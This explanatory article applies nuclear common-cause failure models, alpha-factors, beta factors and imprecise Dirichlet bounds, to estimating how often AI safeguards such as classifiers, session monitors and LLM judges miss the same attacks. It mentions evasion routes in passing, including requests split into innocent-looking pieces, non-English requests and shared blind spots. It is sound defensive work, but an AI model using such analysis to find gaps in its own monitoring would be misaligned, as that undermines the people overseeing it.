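# Estimating how often redundant AI safeguards fail together, using alpha-factors and imprecise Dirichlet bounds

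## Why redundant AI safeguards fail together

In safety engineering, redundancy means giving several components the same job so that a system keeps working when one of them fails. Companies that deploy AI models rely on it to stop harmful outputs. They use classifiers (programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable), monitors that watch what users and AI agents do, and test teams that try to provoke bad behaviour, expecting each check to catch some of what the others miss. Protection depends on how often the checks fail at the same time, which a company may have seen happen twice, or never. Estimating alpha-factors with imprecise Dirichlet bounds, a statistical method borrowed from the study of nuclear power plants, puts lower and upper limits on the proportion of failures that the checks share when there is so little data.

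### Multiplying the miss rates

The method corrects the mistake of multiplying safeguards' failure rates as though the safeguards failed independently. If two filters each miss one attack in ten, multiplying implies that one attack in a hundred gets past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents this product as the arithmetic behind layered defences, but notes that it needs correction wherever the layers do not fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how large the correction can be by imagining ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they always fail together, in which case the nine extra techniques add no protection. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability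 Perspective*, call it naive to turn two failure rates of one in 10,000 into a joint rate of one in 100 million, and they see no feasible way to establish the independence that the calculation requires.

Suppose a company guards its chatbot with three *safeguards*: an input classifier that checks each request before it reaches the model, an output classifier that checks each answer before it reaches the user, and an activity monitor that checks whole sessions and flags those that seem to be building towards something harmful. The three form a *safeguard group* because the company relies on them to back one another up on the same cases. If a user tries to get malware from the chatbot by asking for it in a dozen innocent-looking pieces, the whole attempt is one *demand*, meaning an input or case on which every safeguard in the group should act correctly. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The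 Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, prefer "demand" to "input" because one demand can consist of many inputs, as it does here.

A *failure event* occurs when at least one of the three safeguards misses the attempt, and it is a *joint failure* when two or all three miss it. A joint failure doesn't always end in harm, since the monitor may still stop what both classifiers let through. A *common cause* is a shared condition that makes several safeguards fail on the same demand. For example, if the company trained both classifiers on the same English-language examples, a request in Swahili may slip past both. Two safeguards can also miss the same demand for unrelated reasons. The method bounds the *joint-failure fraction*, which is the share of failure events that are joint, including these coincidences.

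Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested how well multiplying individual miss rates predicts joint misses, using 560 actions by AI agents that a safeguard should have blocked. The safeguards were a rule layer of 174 text patterns and several "judges", which are large language models that read a proposed action and return a verdict. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, so multiplication predicts that both would miss 1.1%. In fact, both missed 5.2%, or 29 of the 560. The prediction was much closer for the rule layer, which missed 13.4%, and one of the judges: both missed 1.3%, compared with a predicted 1.4%. The joint-failure fraction is roughly a third for the two judges and about one in eighteen for the rule layer and a judge.

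Yang counted a referral to a human reviewer as a catch in these figures, and no attacker was adapting to the safeguards. The good result for the rule layer also seems fragile. On a separate collection of cases, where every safeguard missed most of what it should have stopped, the failures of rule layer and judge pairs were only midway between independent and completely coupled. The experiment also shows that testing a safeguard alone can overstate what it adds to the others. Adding a pack of cloud-security rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the pack caught nothing that had been getting past any set of three judges.

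### Hard demands are hard for everyone

Two safeguards can miss the same things even when neither can influence the other. The explanation comes from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical programs reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the finished versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even versions written in complete isolation will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are harder than others.

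Write m_A(x) for the probability that safeguard A misses demand x, and m_B(x) for the same probability for safeguard B. One can read m_A(x) as the proportion of all the classifiers a given training recipe might have produced that would miss x. For one fixed demand, suppose that A and B miss independently, so that both miss with probability m_A(x) × m_B(x). Nobody knows which demand will come next, so the figure of interest is the average of that product over all demands. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

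P(both miss) = (average of m_A) × (average of m_B) + Cov(m_A, m_B)

Multiplying miss rates keeps the first term and throws away the second.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of demands are easy and each safeguard misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each safeguard misses half of them.

| | Easy demands (90%) | Hard demands (10%) | All demands | Prediction by multiplication |
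|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safeguard misses | 1% | 50% | 5.9% | – |
| Two safeguards both miss | 0.01% | 25% | 2.5% | 0.35% |
| Three safeguards all miss | 0.0001% | 12.5% | 1.25% | 0.02% |

With two safeguards, the true joint miss rate is about seven times the rate predicted by assuming independence, and with three it is about sixty times. Nearly all joint misses come from the hard tenth of demands, where adding a third safeguard only halves the joint miss rate. The joint-failure fraction for two safeguards is 27%, compared with 3% if they failed independently. The safeguards in this example share no code or data, only the demands they receive.

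Eckhardt and Lee's original theory treated versions that all come from the same process, so m_A and m_B are the same function and the extra term is its variance. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if practically every demand is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that come from different methods, which makes the extra term a covariance. Popov and Littlewood explain that the covariance can be negative if what is hard for one method is easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. That possibility is the theoretical case for combining unlike safeguards, such as a set of text patterns and a language model. Both results concern averages over the versions that could have been produced. A particular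 pair of safeguards can fail together more or less often than the formula predicts, which is one reason to measure.

Redundancy can lose much of its benefit even when each component is excellent. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a spread of difficulty across inputs and compared a majority vote of five versions with a single version that fails twice in 10,000 runs. If the versions failed independently, the vote would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude. In their model it cut the rate by about two, and getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions instead of five.

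*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first large test designed to check whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program then ran on a million random cases. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 got more than 99.9% of the cases right. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independence would have produced about 126. About half of the faults involved more than one program. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then occurred across both universities, so a common classroom does not explain them. For example, more than one student forgot that three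 points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application, but *Mitigating potential deviations*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, reports that later experiments agree with it. The paper advises builders of self-driving vehicles not to assume independence between machine-learning components and to take the correlation from experimental data where they can.

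### What AI safeguards have in common

Those students shared an education and a difficult problem, but AI safeguards often share actual parts, which gives them further ways to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sorts these shared dependencies into six kinds. The paper is about AI models that write, defend and attack software, but its list applies to a safeguard group with little change.

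| What the safeguards share | What tends to follow | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same idea of what looks normal, and exposure to the same poisoned examples | Disclosure of overlapping data; marked items planted in public sources |
| Model family | Almost identical errors; an attack on one model works on its relatives | Comparison of errors on cases with known flaws |
| Training procedure and vendor | Common habits of refusal; a model's preference for text like its own | Tests across vendors, with authorship hidden |
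| Toolchain (prompts, retrieval sources, scanners) | One injected instruction or configuration error repeats everywhere | Configuration audit; planted injections |
| Type of check (learned, rule-based or formal proof) | Learned checks share blind spots; rules and proofs avoid them for the faults they cover | Separate results for each class of fault |
| Specification, or whatever the check compares against | An error in the specification passes every check that relies on it | Review by the people who own the requirement |

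Changing vendor, the obvious remedy, addresses the third row and part of the second, but not the first, because vendors usually train on overlapping public text. The last row is the hardest to address because better engineering does not help. If the company's written policy omits a type of weapon, all three safeguards can apply the policy perfectly and still let through a request about that weapon.

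Safeguards can also depend on the same source of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe self-driving cars in which a separate safety system checks the main system's manoeuvres against the same computed picture of the road. If the cameras and their software overlook a pedestrian, the pedestrian will be missing from the picture both systems use. An activity monitor that reads only the output classifier's log would likewise miss anything absent from that log.

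*SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered guardrails on generative AI, includes a proof that adding layers cannot lower the certifiable joint miss rate below the probability of a condition that defeats every layer at once. If such a condition may arise on one demand in 200, no number of layers can guarantee a joint miss rate below one in 200 until someone removes the condition. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that reviewers with no component in common still miss the same hard cases, so removing shared components can eliminate only part of the correlation. How large a part is unclear. Yang's estimates of how much of the coupling between judges came from difficulty alone ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on how he measured difficulty and defined a miss. One advantage of counting joint failures is that it doesn't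 require settling this question first.

Ghanem proposes measuring the correlation with a *coincident-failure ratio*, defined for a builder (a model that produces something) and a verifier that checks it. The numerator is the observed rate at which the builder's flaws escape the verifier. The denominator is the rate expected under independence, which is the builder's flaw rate multiplied by the verifier's miss rate on flaws from other sources. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio above 1 means the verifier is worse at catching this builder's flaws than flaws from other sources. The article reports no new experiment, but Ghanem cites a 2026 repeat of the Knight–Leveson test in which programs written by AI coding agents also failed together.

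For two safeguards that check the same demands, the natural counterpart is the observed joint miss rate divided by the product of the separate miss rates. This ratio is 7.2 in the invented example above, about 4.7 for Yang's two judges, and 0.9 for his rule layer with a judge. If a company has never seen a joint failure, the ratio is zero, but twenty failures are too few to show that the safeguards never miss the same demand.

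### Estimating from almost nothing

Two probability distributions help with this. Each failure event is like one roll of a loaded die whose faces read "one safeguard failed", "two failed" and "all three failed". If the loading is known, the *multinomial distribution* gives the probability of any tally, such as 17 ones, 2 twos and 1 three in twenty rolls. In practice, analysts have the tally and need to estimate the loading. A *Dirichlet distribution* spreads probability over all the possible loadings, which are the sets of three fractions that add up to one. A Dirichlet distribution chosen before looking at the data is called a *Dirichlet prior*, and it has the same effect as adding imagined rolls to the real ones.

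Suppose twenty failure events each involved only one safeguard, and the prior counts as two imagined events. An analyst who expected half of all failure events to be joint adds one imagined joint failure and estimates the joint share at 1 in 22, or 4.5%. A more optimistic colleague who expected one in twenty adds a tenth of a joint failure and estimates 0.45%. Their estimates differ tenfold on the same data. The statistician Peter Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* updates a whole set of priors at once and reports the lowest and highest estimates.

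Nuclear engineers developed the alpha-factor model for redundant equipment such as pumps and emergency diesel generators. It sorts failure events by the number of components that failed. Reliability researchers later combined it with Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model. Applying the combination to AI safeguards is a proposal, and no published study appears to have done it in full. The closest work is by Ghanem and Al-Bander, who apply the older, simpler beta-factor model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. Its single parameter, the *beta factor*, is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. They set it at 0.90 for an auditor from the same model family as the system it audits, and they state that they chose this value and did not measure it.

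Joint failures are much easier to estimate for pumps than for classifiers, because operators can pool decades of records from many plants that run similar equipment. A company that replaces a classifier every few months has to start its count again or argue that the old count still applies. Ghanem recommends measuring again after every change of model, vendor or fine-tuning.

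## What the alpha-factor model measures

*Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, by O'Connor and Mosleh, traces the alpha-factor model to a 1987 proposal by Mosleh and Siu. The model is now one of the standard models of joint failure in American nuclear risk assessment, and it does not account for the causes of failures. An *alpha-factor*, written α_j, is the fraction of failure events in which exactly j of the k components in a group fail. A group of three safeguards has three alpha-factors: α_1 for events in which exactly one safeguard fails, α_2 for two and α_3 for all three. They add up to one, so the joint-failure fraction is α_2 + α_3, or 1 − α_1.

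### From failure rates to alpha-factors

Underneath the fractions is a set of failure rates. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, begin with these rates and assume that the components are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their labels changes no probability. For safeguards A, B and C:

- q_1 is the rate at which A fails alone. B alone and C alone have the same rate.
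- q_2 is the rate at which A and B fail while C works. The other two pairs have the same rate.
- q_3 is the rate at which all three fail.

For a pump these are failures per year. For a safeguard they are probabilities per demand.

Each q refers to one particular set of safeguards. There are three ways for one safeguard to fail alone, three possible pairs and one triple, so failure events of any kind occur at the rate 3q_1 + 3q_2 + q_3. The alpha-factors are the three parts of that sum as fractions of the whole:

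α_1 = 3q_1 / (3q_1 + 3q_2 + q_3)

α_2 = 3q_2 / (3q_1 + 3q_2 + q_3)

α_3 = q_3 / (3q_1 + 3q_2 + q_3)

The *total failure rate* of one safeguard, q_t, is the rate an observer would see by watching A and ignoring the others. A can fail alone, with B, with C, or with both, so

q_t = q_1 + 2q_2 + q_3

Getting back from the alpha-factors to the q's takes one trick, which is to count individual misses instead of events. The average failure event contains α_1 + 2α_2 + 3α_3 misses. Multiplying that average by the rate of failure events gives the rate of misses by all three safeguards together, which is 3q_t. The rate of failure events is therefore 3q_t / (α_1 + 2α_2 + 3α_3). A fraction α_j of those events involve exactly j safeguards, and they divide equally among the possible sets of j safeguards. For a group of any size k, the result is

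q_j = [1 / C(k−1, j−1)] × [jα_j / Σℓα_ℓ] × q_t

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n, and Σℓα_ℓ = α_1 + 2α_2 + … + kα_k is the average number of misses per event.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the company runs all three safeguards on 2,000 attacks. Exactly one safeguard misses 90 of them, exactly two miss 6, and all three miss 4, with the misses spread evenly among the safeguards. The 100 failure events give alpha-factors of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The average event contains 1.14 misses, which makes 114 misses in all, or 38 for each safeguard, and q_t is 38 in 2,000, or 1.9%. The formula then gives

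q_1 = (0.90 / 1.14) × 1.9% = 1.5%

q_2 = ½ × (0.12 / 1.14) × 1.9% = 0.1%

q_3 = (0.12 / 1.14) × 1.9% = 0.2%

The counts agree: A alone missed 30 attacks, A and B alone missed 2, and all three missed 4.

### Plenty of data on one part, little on the other

Engineers use the formula because q_t and the alpha-factors usually come from different records, though it isn't needed when a single test supplies every number, as here. Troffaes and colleagues explain that failure data often cover one component at a time, which makes q_t easy to estimate, while far fewer data show which components failed together. Records of joint failures are becoming rarer in nuclear power. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, report that American plants recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 and 13 in 2017–2020.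 Only two of the 13 were complete failures of the whole group. Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become harder to make and think the field may need a new method.

An AI company is in a similar position. It can run an input classifier over 100,000 labelled requests overnight and learn its miss rate precisely. Testing the classifier together with the activity monitor requires whole sessions, which take longer to write and label, and real incidents involving both may be very rare. However, Stott, Britton and colleagues point out in *Common Cause Failure Modeling* that an analyst can estimate alpha-factors from failure events alone, without knowing the number of demands. A company with records of twenty incidents can therefore work out what fraction were joint, even if it doesn't know how many attacks its users attempted.

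The split assumes that alpha-factors counted in one place stay roughly the same when used in another. O'Connor and Mosleh list this among the limitations of all such ratio models. There is some reason for caution, because the fractions in the nuclear data differ quite a lot between kinds of equipment. Ma and colleagues found that starting estimates based only on pumps were about 40–70% lower than the generic ones for all equipment, while those based only on strainers (filters that keep debris out of the water) were about two to three times higher.

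An alpha-factor is also an average over causes. For one group of motor-driven pumps, Ma and colleagues put α_2 at 1.07% overall but at 3.47% for failures with an environmental cause such as heat or debris. The overall figure weights each cause by its share of the failure events. The same presumably applies to AI safeguards. If both classifiers learned mostly from English, requests in Swahili may produce mainly joint failures and misspelled English requests mainly single ones. The company's α_2 would then depend on how much Swahili is in the test.

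### Share of events and share of misses

In the 2,000-attack example, 10% of failure events are joint, but 21% of the input classifier's misses are shared with at least one other safeguard. A joint failure counts as one event but adds a miss for every safeguard involved, so joint failures make up a larger share of any one safeguard's misses than of all failure events.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
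|---|---|---|
| Failure events that are joint (the joint-failure fraction) | 10 of 100 events | 10% |
| A's misses that at least one other safeguard also misses | 8 of A's 38 misses | 21% |
| A's misses that B also misses | 6 of 38 | 16% |
| A's misses that both B and C also miss | 4 of 38 | 11% |

The second row is the *component share*, which is the sum of jα_j over the joint failures (j = 2 and above) divided by the same sum over all failures. Troffaes and colleagues use an example with four components whose alpha-factors are 0.95, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005. In this example, 5% of failure events are joint, but the component share is (0.06 + 0.045 + 0.02) / 1.075, or 11.6%.

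Converting between the joint-failure fraction and the component share requires the whole set of alpha-factors. With four components, a joint-failure fraction of 5% corresponds to a component share of 9.5% if every joint failure involves exactly two components, and 17.4% if every joint failure involves all four.

Specialists have trouble with this distinction too. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) describes two definitions of the alpha-factor in the nuclear literature. One counts events, and the other weights each event by the number of failed components. The data for pairs of emergency diesel generators contain about 145 single failures to start and one joint failure. If each test covered both generators, α_2 is 0.68% by the first definition and 1.36% by the second.

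Each definition has its own formula for recovering q_j, and putting the alpha-factor from one into the formula for the other gives a wrong answer. O'Connor and Mosleh's paper seems to do this in an invented example, where two generators face 29,750 demands, only one fails on 343 of them, and both fail on 7. The joint-failure fraction is 7 in 350, or 2%, and each generator's total failure probability, q_t, is 0.6%. O'Connor and Mosleh multiply these and get a 0.012% chance that both fail. If every demand called on both generators, which is the reading that matches the 0.6%, both failed on 7 of 29,750 demands, or 0.024%. The correct fraction to multiply by q_t is the component share, which is 14 in 357, or 3.9%. Using the joint-failure fraction instead gives about half the observed rate of double failures.

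Depending on how it collects its data, a company can measure one share when it means to measure the other. Nuclear plants test some equipment all at once and other equipment one component at a time, and when a diesel generator fails its test, the staff then check the others. A joint failure of two generators is then twice as likely to be found as a single failure, because either generator may be the one under test. Stott and colleagues argue that engineers had wrongly treated the alpha-factors as independent of the testing scheme. The equivalent for an AI company would be to audit the input classifier's decisions and check the other safeguards' logs only when it finds a miss. In the 2,000-attack example, the company would find 38 misses, 8 of them joint, and might well report 21% as the joint-failure fraction. Running every safeguard on every test case avoids the problem.

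### Beta factors and larger groups

The component share is close in spirit to the beta factor, which counts only failures with a common cause. Karl Fleming's beta-factor model of 1975 adds a strong assumption, that a common cause always defeats the whole group. With three safeguards, this means

q_1 = (1 − β)q_t, q_2 = 0, q_3 = βq_t

In alpha-factor terms, the beta-factor model sets α_2 to zero and α_3 to β / (3 − 2β), so a beta factor of 10% corresponds to a joint-failure fraction of 3.6%. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) describes the beta factor as still the default in engineering standards, with typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment.

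The beta-factor model needs only one number for joint failures, which is an advantage when data are scarce. Whether it overstates or understates the risk depends on how many failures it takes to cause harm. In the four-component example, with β set equal to the component share of 11.6%, the model has all four components failing together at 11.6% of q_t. The alpha-factors give a rate of 0.02 / 1.075 of q_t, or 1.9%, so the beta-factor model overstates it about sixfold. But it understates the rate at which two or more components fail together, giving 11.6% of q_t where the alpha-factors give 18.6%. The beta-factor model is therefore too pessimistic for a company that needs only one of its four safeguards to work. It is too optimistic if the company blocks a request only when at least three of the four flag it, because two failures are then enough to let the request through.

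Measuring every pair would not fill the gap, as Lagos and Ávila's work shows. They were comparing policies for repairing networks of up to 30 components, and they wanted their models of simultaneous failure to start from the same amount of dependence. They therefore gave six models the same *pairwise beta factor*, which is the fraction of one component's failure rate that comes from events that also disable a particular other component. The six models are identical for every pair. Yet with 30 components and a pairwise beta factor of 20%, the average number of components that fail in the first failure event ranges from 1.24 to 6.0 across the models.

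Two of their models are easy to work out for three safeguards. In the *lethal-shock model*, each safeguard sometimes fails on its own, and occasionally a shock defeats all three, as in the beta-factor model. In the version of the *binomial failure rate model* that Lagos and Ávila use, every failure comes from a shock, and each shock defeats each safeguard independently with probability β. All three safeguards fail together at a rate of βq_t in the lethal-shock model and β²q_t in the binomial model.

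| Three safeguards, pairwise beta factor 20% | Lethal shock | Binomial shock |
|---|---|---|
| A's misses that B also misses | 20% | 20% |
| A's misses that both B and C also miss | 20% | 4% |
| Joint-failure fraction | 7.7% | 21.3% |

The binomial model has nearly three times the joint-failure fraction but one fifth the rate of total defeat, because most of its joint failures involve only two safeguards. So the joint-failure fraction does not show which of two groups is more likely to let a harmful output past all its safeguards. That comparison requires a separate estimate of α_3, which only tests that run all three safeguards on the same demands can provide. Pairwise results like these are compatible with any rate of total defeat from zero to 20% of q_t.

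### Coincidences on test prompts

The formulas above also apply to AI tests, although a joint failure means something different there. On any demand exactly one outcome occurs (none fail, only A fails, only A and B fail, and so on), so the sums hold whether or not the safeguards are independent.

Troffaes and colleagues assume that failures occur at random moments in continuous time and that repair is immediate. Two independent pumps will never break at exactly the same instant, so with precise records q_2 and q_3 are zero unless something connects the pumps, and every joint failure is evidence of a common cause. A test prompt, by contrast, gives each safeguard one chance to fail on the same item, and two unrelated safeguards will sometimes both miss it by luck. If each has miss rate p and they are independent, both miss with probability p², and at least one misses with probability 2p − p².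 Luck alone therefore produces a joint-failure fraction of

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

| Miss rate of each safeguard | Joint-failure fraction from luck, two safeguards | The same, three safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| 40% | 25% | 45% |

Nuclear engineers also test standby equipment on demand, but they can usually ignore joint failures that happen by chance because the equipment so rarely fails. Degonish uses a probability of 0.22% that a diesel generator fails to start. At that rate, chance would account for about 0.16 joint failures among the 146 failure events in the data, which include one joint failure. Safeguards facing difficult attacks are often in the lower half of the table. If two classifiers each miss 40% of a hard test set and a quarter of the failure events are joint, the company has found no sign of dependence,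 because independent classifiers would produce the same share.

To separate luck from shared causes, suppose that a common shock defeats both safeguards with probability γ, and that when there is no shock each misses independently with probability r. A safeguard then catches a demand only if there is no shock and it does not miss on its own, so

1 − p = (1 − γ)(1 − r)

Both safeguards catch the demand with probability (1 − γ)(1 − r)². In terms of quantities a test can measure, that probability is 1 − 2p + P_both, where P_both is the observed rate at which both miss. Squaring the first equation and dividing by the second removes r:

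1 − γ = (1 − p)² / (1 − 2p + P_both)

Rearranging gives the shock probability, and dividing by p gives the share of one safeguard's misses that come from shocks:

γ = (P_both − p²) / (1 − 2p + P_both), β = γ / p

These formulas assume that both safeguards have the same miss rate; safeguards with different rates need a separate rate for each. The two language-model judges in Yang's experiment meet this assumption, since each missed 10.5% of the actions. They missed the same 5.2%, so γ is about 4.8% and β about 46%. Without the correction, the share of one judge's misses that the other also made is 49%. The correction is small here because chance explains little of the overlap. It matters more for a hypothetical pair of safeguards that each miss 40% of demands and both miss 20%. Half of each safeguard's misses are shared, but γ is 10% and β is only 25%, so the uncorrected figure overstates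 their dependence.

The shock in these equations is a device for fitting the data and need not correspond to any real event. In the invented example of easy and hard demands, the safeguards shared nothing except the demands. Each safeguard missed 5.9% of demands, and both safeguards in a pair missed 2.5%. The formulas turn this into a β of about 40%, although no demand was certain to defeat both safeguards. Extending the fitted shock to a third safeguard predicts that all three will miss 2.4% of demands, when the true figure is 1.25%. The formulas correct for failures that coincide by chance, but they cannot separate the effect of difficult demands from that of shared training data, and a β fitted to two safeguards does not reliably predict how often three will fail together.

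Whether to correct for coincidence depends on how the estimate will be used. An attack that gets past every safeguard does the same harm whether the cause was a shared weakness or chance, so an estimate of the stack's overall miss rate should include coincidental joint failures. The correction is useful when a company wants to know how much it could gain by removing shared weaknesses, or to apply old alpha-factors to safeguards with a different miss rate. If retraining cuts both miss rates from 40% to 10%, the part of the joint-failure fraction due to chance falls from 25% to about 5%, even if the company has done nothing about shared causes.

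For a system of three components that needs two of them to work, Stott and colleagues approximate the failure probability as 3q_1² + 3q_2 + q_3. The 3q_1² term adds chance coincidences of independent failures, because their q_2 and q_3 cover only common causes. If a company takes its alpha-factors from prompts on which it counted every joint miss, q_2 and q_3 already include the coincidences, and adding the term would count them twice. In the 2,000-attack example, the correct probability that two or more safeguards miss is 3q_2 + q_3, or 0.5%, and the extra term would raise the estimate to nearly 0.57%.

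The correction doesn't help a company that hasn't seen a joint failure. When P_both is zero, the formula for γ gives a negative probability, such as −1.25% for two safeguards that each miss 10% of demands. A small test can easily produce no joint failures by chance, even when the safeguards share a weakness.

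## Counting failures from tests and incident reports

Most of the judgement in estimating alpha-factors is in counting the failure events. The 2,000 attacks in the previous section's example can yield a joint-failure fraction of 6%, 10%, 16% or 100%, depending on which failures the company records.

### Recording a test

The company first decides which safeguards form the group. Nuclear engineers make the same choice for plant components. Guidance cited by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a group as components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause and are usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. AI safeguards need not be similar in these ways to form a group, as long as they share a job.

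The choice of group affects the joint-failure fraction. In the 2,000-attack example, leaving out the activity monitor lowers the fraction from 10% to 8.6%. The counts change from 90 single, 6 double and 4 triple failures to 64 single and 6 double, because the 30 attacks that only the monitor missed are no longer counted, 4 of the double failures become single, and the 4 triple failures become double. A company that chooses its group after seeing the results can choose the one with the lower fraction, so it should record the group beforehand, along with each safeguard's version, prompt and threshold.

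Counting failures also requires a written definition of a miss for each safeguard. This is easy for the input classifier, which either blocks a request or lets it through. The activity monitor needs a deadline, because a flag is no use if it arrives two days after a user has left with working malware. A flag that goes to a human reviewer is harder to classify. Yang counted such referrals as catches, which is reasonable if reviewers read them promptly and less so if they read only one in five.

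The output classifier raises a different problem, because testing it requires a harmful answer. If the chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the output classifier correctly passes the refusal. That result is neither a miss nor a catch, so the request doesn't count as a demand on the whole group of safeguards. The company can drop the request from the count, or it can give the output classifier a harmful answer written in advance.

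The company then runs every safeguard on every test item, even after one of them has blocked it, and records the results in a row:

| Demand | Input classifier | Output classifier | Activity monitor | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | caught | caught | caught | 0 |
| 2 | missed | caught | caught | 1 |
| 3 | missed | missed | caught | 2 |
| 4 | caught | caught | missed | 1 |
| 5 | missed | missed | missed | 3 |

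Demand 1 is not a failure event, so it is excluded from the fractions. The other four demands give 2 single failures, 1 double and 1 triple. Each row is one demand, even if the same item is run ten times. The rows are worth keeping as well as the totals, because the fractions for a different group can't be recalculated from the totals alone.

Mistakes in the test set distort the rarest counts most. If someone has labelled a harmless request as an attack, good safeguards will all let it through, and the log will show a triple failure. Four such items among the 2,000 would account for all 4 triple failures in the example. Reviewers should therefore check the labels by hand for single failures as well as joint ones. Checking only the joint failures can remove only joint failures from the tally, which pushes the estimate down.

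### When one safeguard hides another's misses

In ordinary operation, safeguards often work in sequence, so a request that the first one blocks never reaches the rest. This saves money and is sensible protection, but it makes the failure count incomplete, because no one observes whether the later safeguards would have failed on that request.

Suppose the company runs the same 2,000 attacks through the input classifier, then the output classifier, then the activity monitor, and each safeguard stops the attacks it catches. The input classifier misses 38 attacks. The output classifier receives only those 38 and stops 32, and the monitor stops 2 of the remaining 6. The log contains 32 single failures, 2 double failures and 4 triple failures. Joint failures therefore make up 6 of the 38 logged events, or 16%, compared with a true figure of 10%.

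The log omits 62 failure events, nearly all of them single failures, in which the input classifier caught an attack that one or both of the other safeguards would have missed. It also records two double failures as single ones, because the output classifier stopped those attacks before they reached the monitor, which would have missed them too.

In this example the sequence makes the joint-failure fraction look too high, but it can also hide a shared weakness completely. If the output classifier and the monitor both missed every attack in Swahili while the input classifier caught them all, the log would not show the weakness. It would show up only when the input classifier also began to miss these attacks, perhaps after an update, and by then no safeguard would stop them. The sequential log correctly records how often an attack passes all three safeguards, which is 4 times in 2,000. It can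 support a claim about the stack's record so far, but not an estimate of how much the safeguards' failures overlap.

The remedy is to run every safeguard to completion in a closed test environment, where a harmful answer can reach the output classifier without reaching a user. For live traffic, the company can choose a random sample of requests before any safeguard has acted and run all three on the whole sample. This does not distort the fractions, because the selection does not depend on what the safeguards did. People still have to label the sample, though, and if only one request in 10,000 is an attack, an affordable sample may contain hardly any attacks.

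Whole sessions are harder to test. When the input classifier blocks a user's third message, the user changes the fourth in response. Nobody can know how the session would have gone without the block, so there is no complete session on which to test the monitor. Scripted sessions avoid this problem, but their attackers do not react to the safeguards.

### Events that fit two categories

In a test with fixed items, it is clear which misses belong together, but in logs of real use it often isn't. Suppose the input classifier misses a suspicious message from one account, and an hour later the activity monitor misses a different burst of activity from the same account. If both were part of one attempt to build malware, they count as one demand and one joint failure. If they were unrelated, they count as two demands and two single failures.

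Nuclear analysts describe doubtful events with an *impact vector*, a list of weights for each number of components that may have failed. For two pumps, the vector (0, 0, 1) means that both certainly failed, and (0, 0.5, 0.5) means that the analyst is evenly split between one failure and two. The NRC set out the approach in two 1990s reports, NUREG/CR-5485 and NUREG/CR-6268. The second is still the basis for coding the events used to estimate American alpha-factors, according to *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026).

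The weights come from three judgements, each usually on a short scale such as 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The analyst decides how close each component came to complete failure (p), how close together in time the failures were (q), and how likely they are to share a cause (c). The product w = c × q is the weight on the failures belonging together. For two components, that part of the vector is

w × [(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2), p_1(1 − p_2) + p_2(1 − p_1), p_1p_2]

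The remaining weight treats the failures as separate events, one for each component:

(1 − w) × [1 − p_1, p_1, 0] + (1 − w) × [1 − p_2, p_2, 0]

Suppose one pump has stopped, another is running badly enough to score 0.5, and the same contaminated oil certainly damaged both. Then p_1 = 1, p_2 = 0.5 and w = 1, and the result is (0, 0.5, 0.5). If both pumps have stopped but a shared cause is only as likely as not, then w = 0.5 and the result is (0, 1, 0.5). These weights add up to 1.5 because the analyst considers one shared event and two separate events equally likely. Adding up the vectors for every event in the log gives the counts for the alpha-factors.

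AI safeguards need a slightly different version. The definition of a miss settles most cases of partial failure in advance, so p is normally 0 or 1. The weight w should express only the chance that both misses belong to the same demand, because the joint-failure fraction includes coincidences. A nuclear analyst instead considers whether two failures share a cause, and may record unrelated failures as separate events even if they happened together.

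An invented log for two safeguards has 36 clear single failures, 1 clear joint failure, and 3 doubtful pairs of misses like the ones at ten and eleven o'clock. With w = 0.5, each doubtful pair adds one single failure and half a joint failure, so the counts are 39 single failures and 2.5 joint failures.

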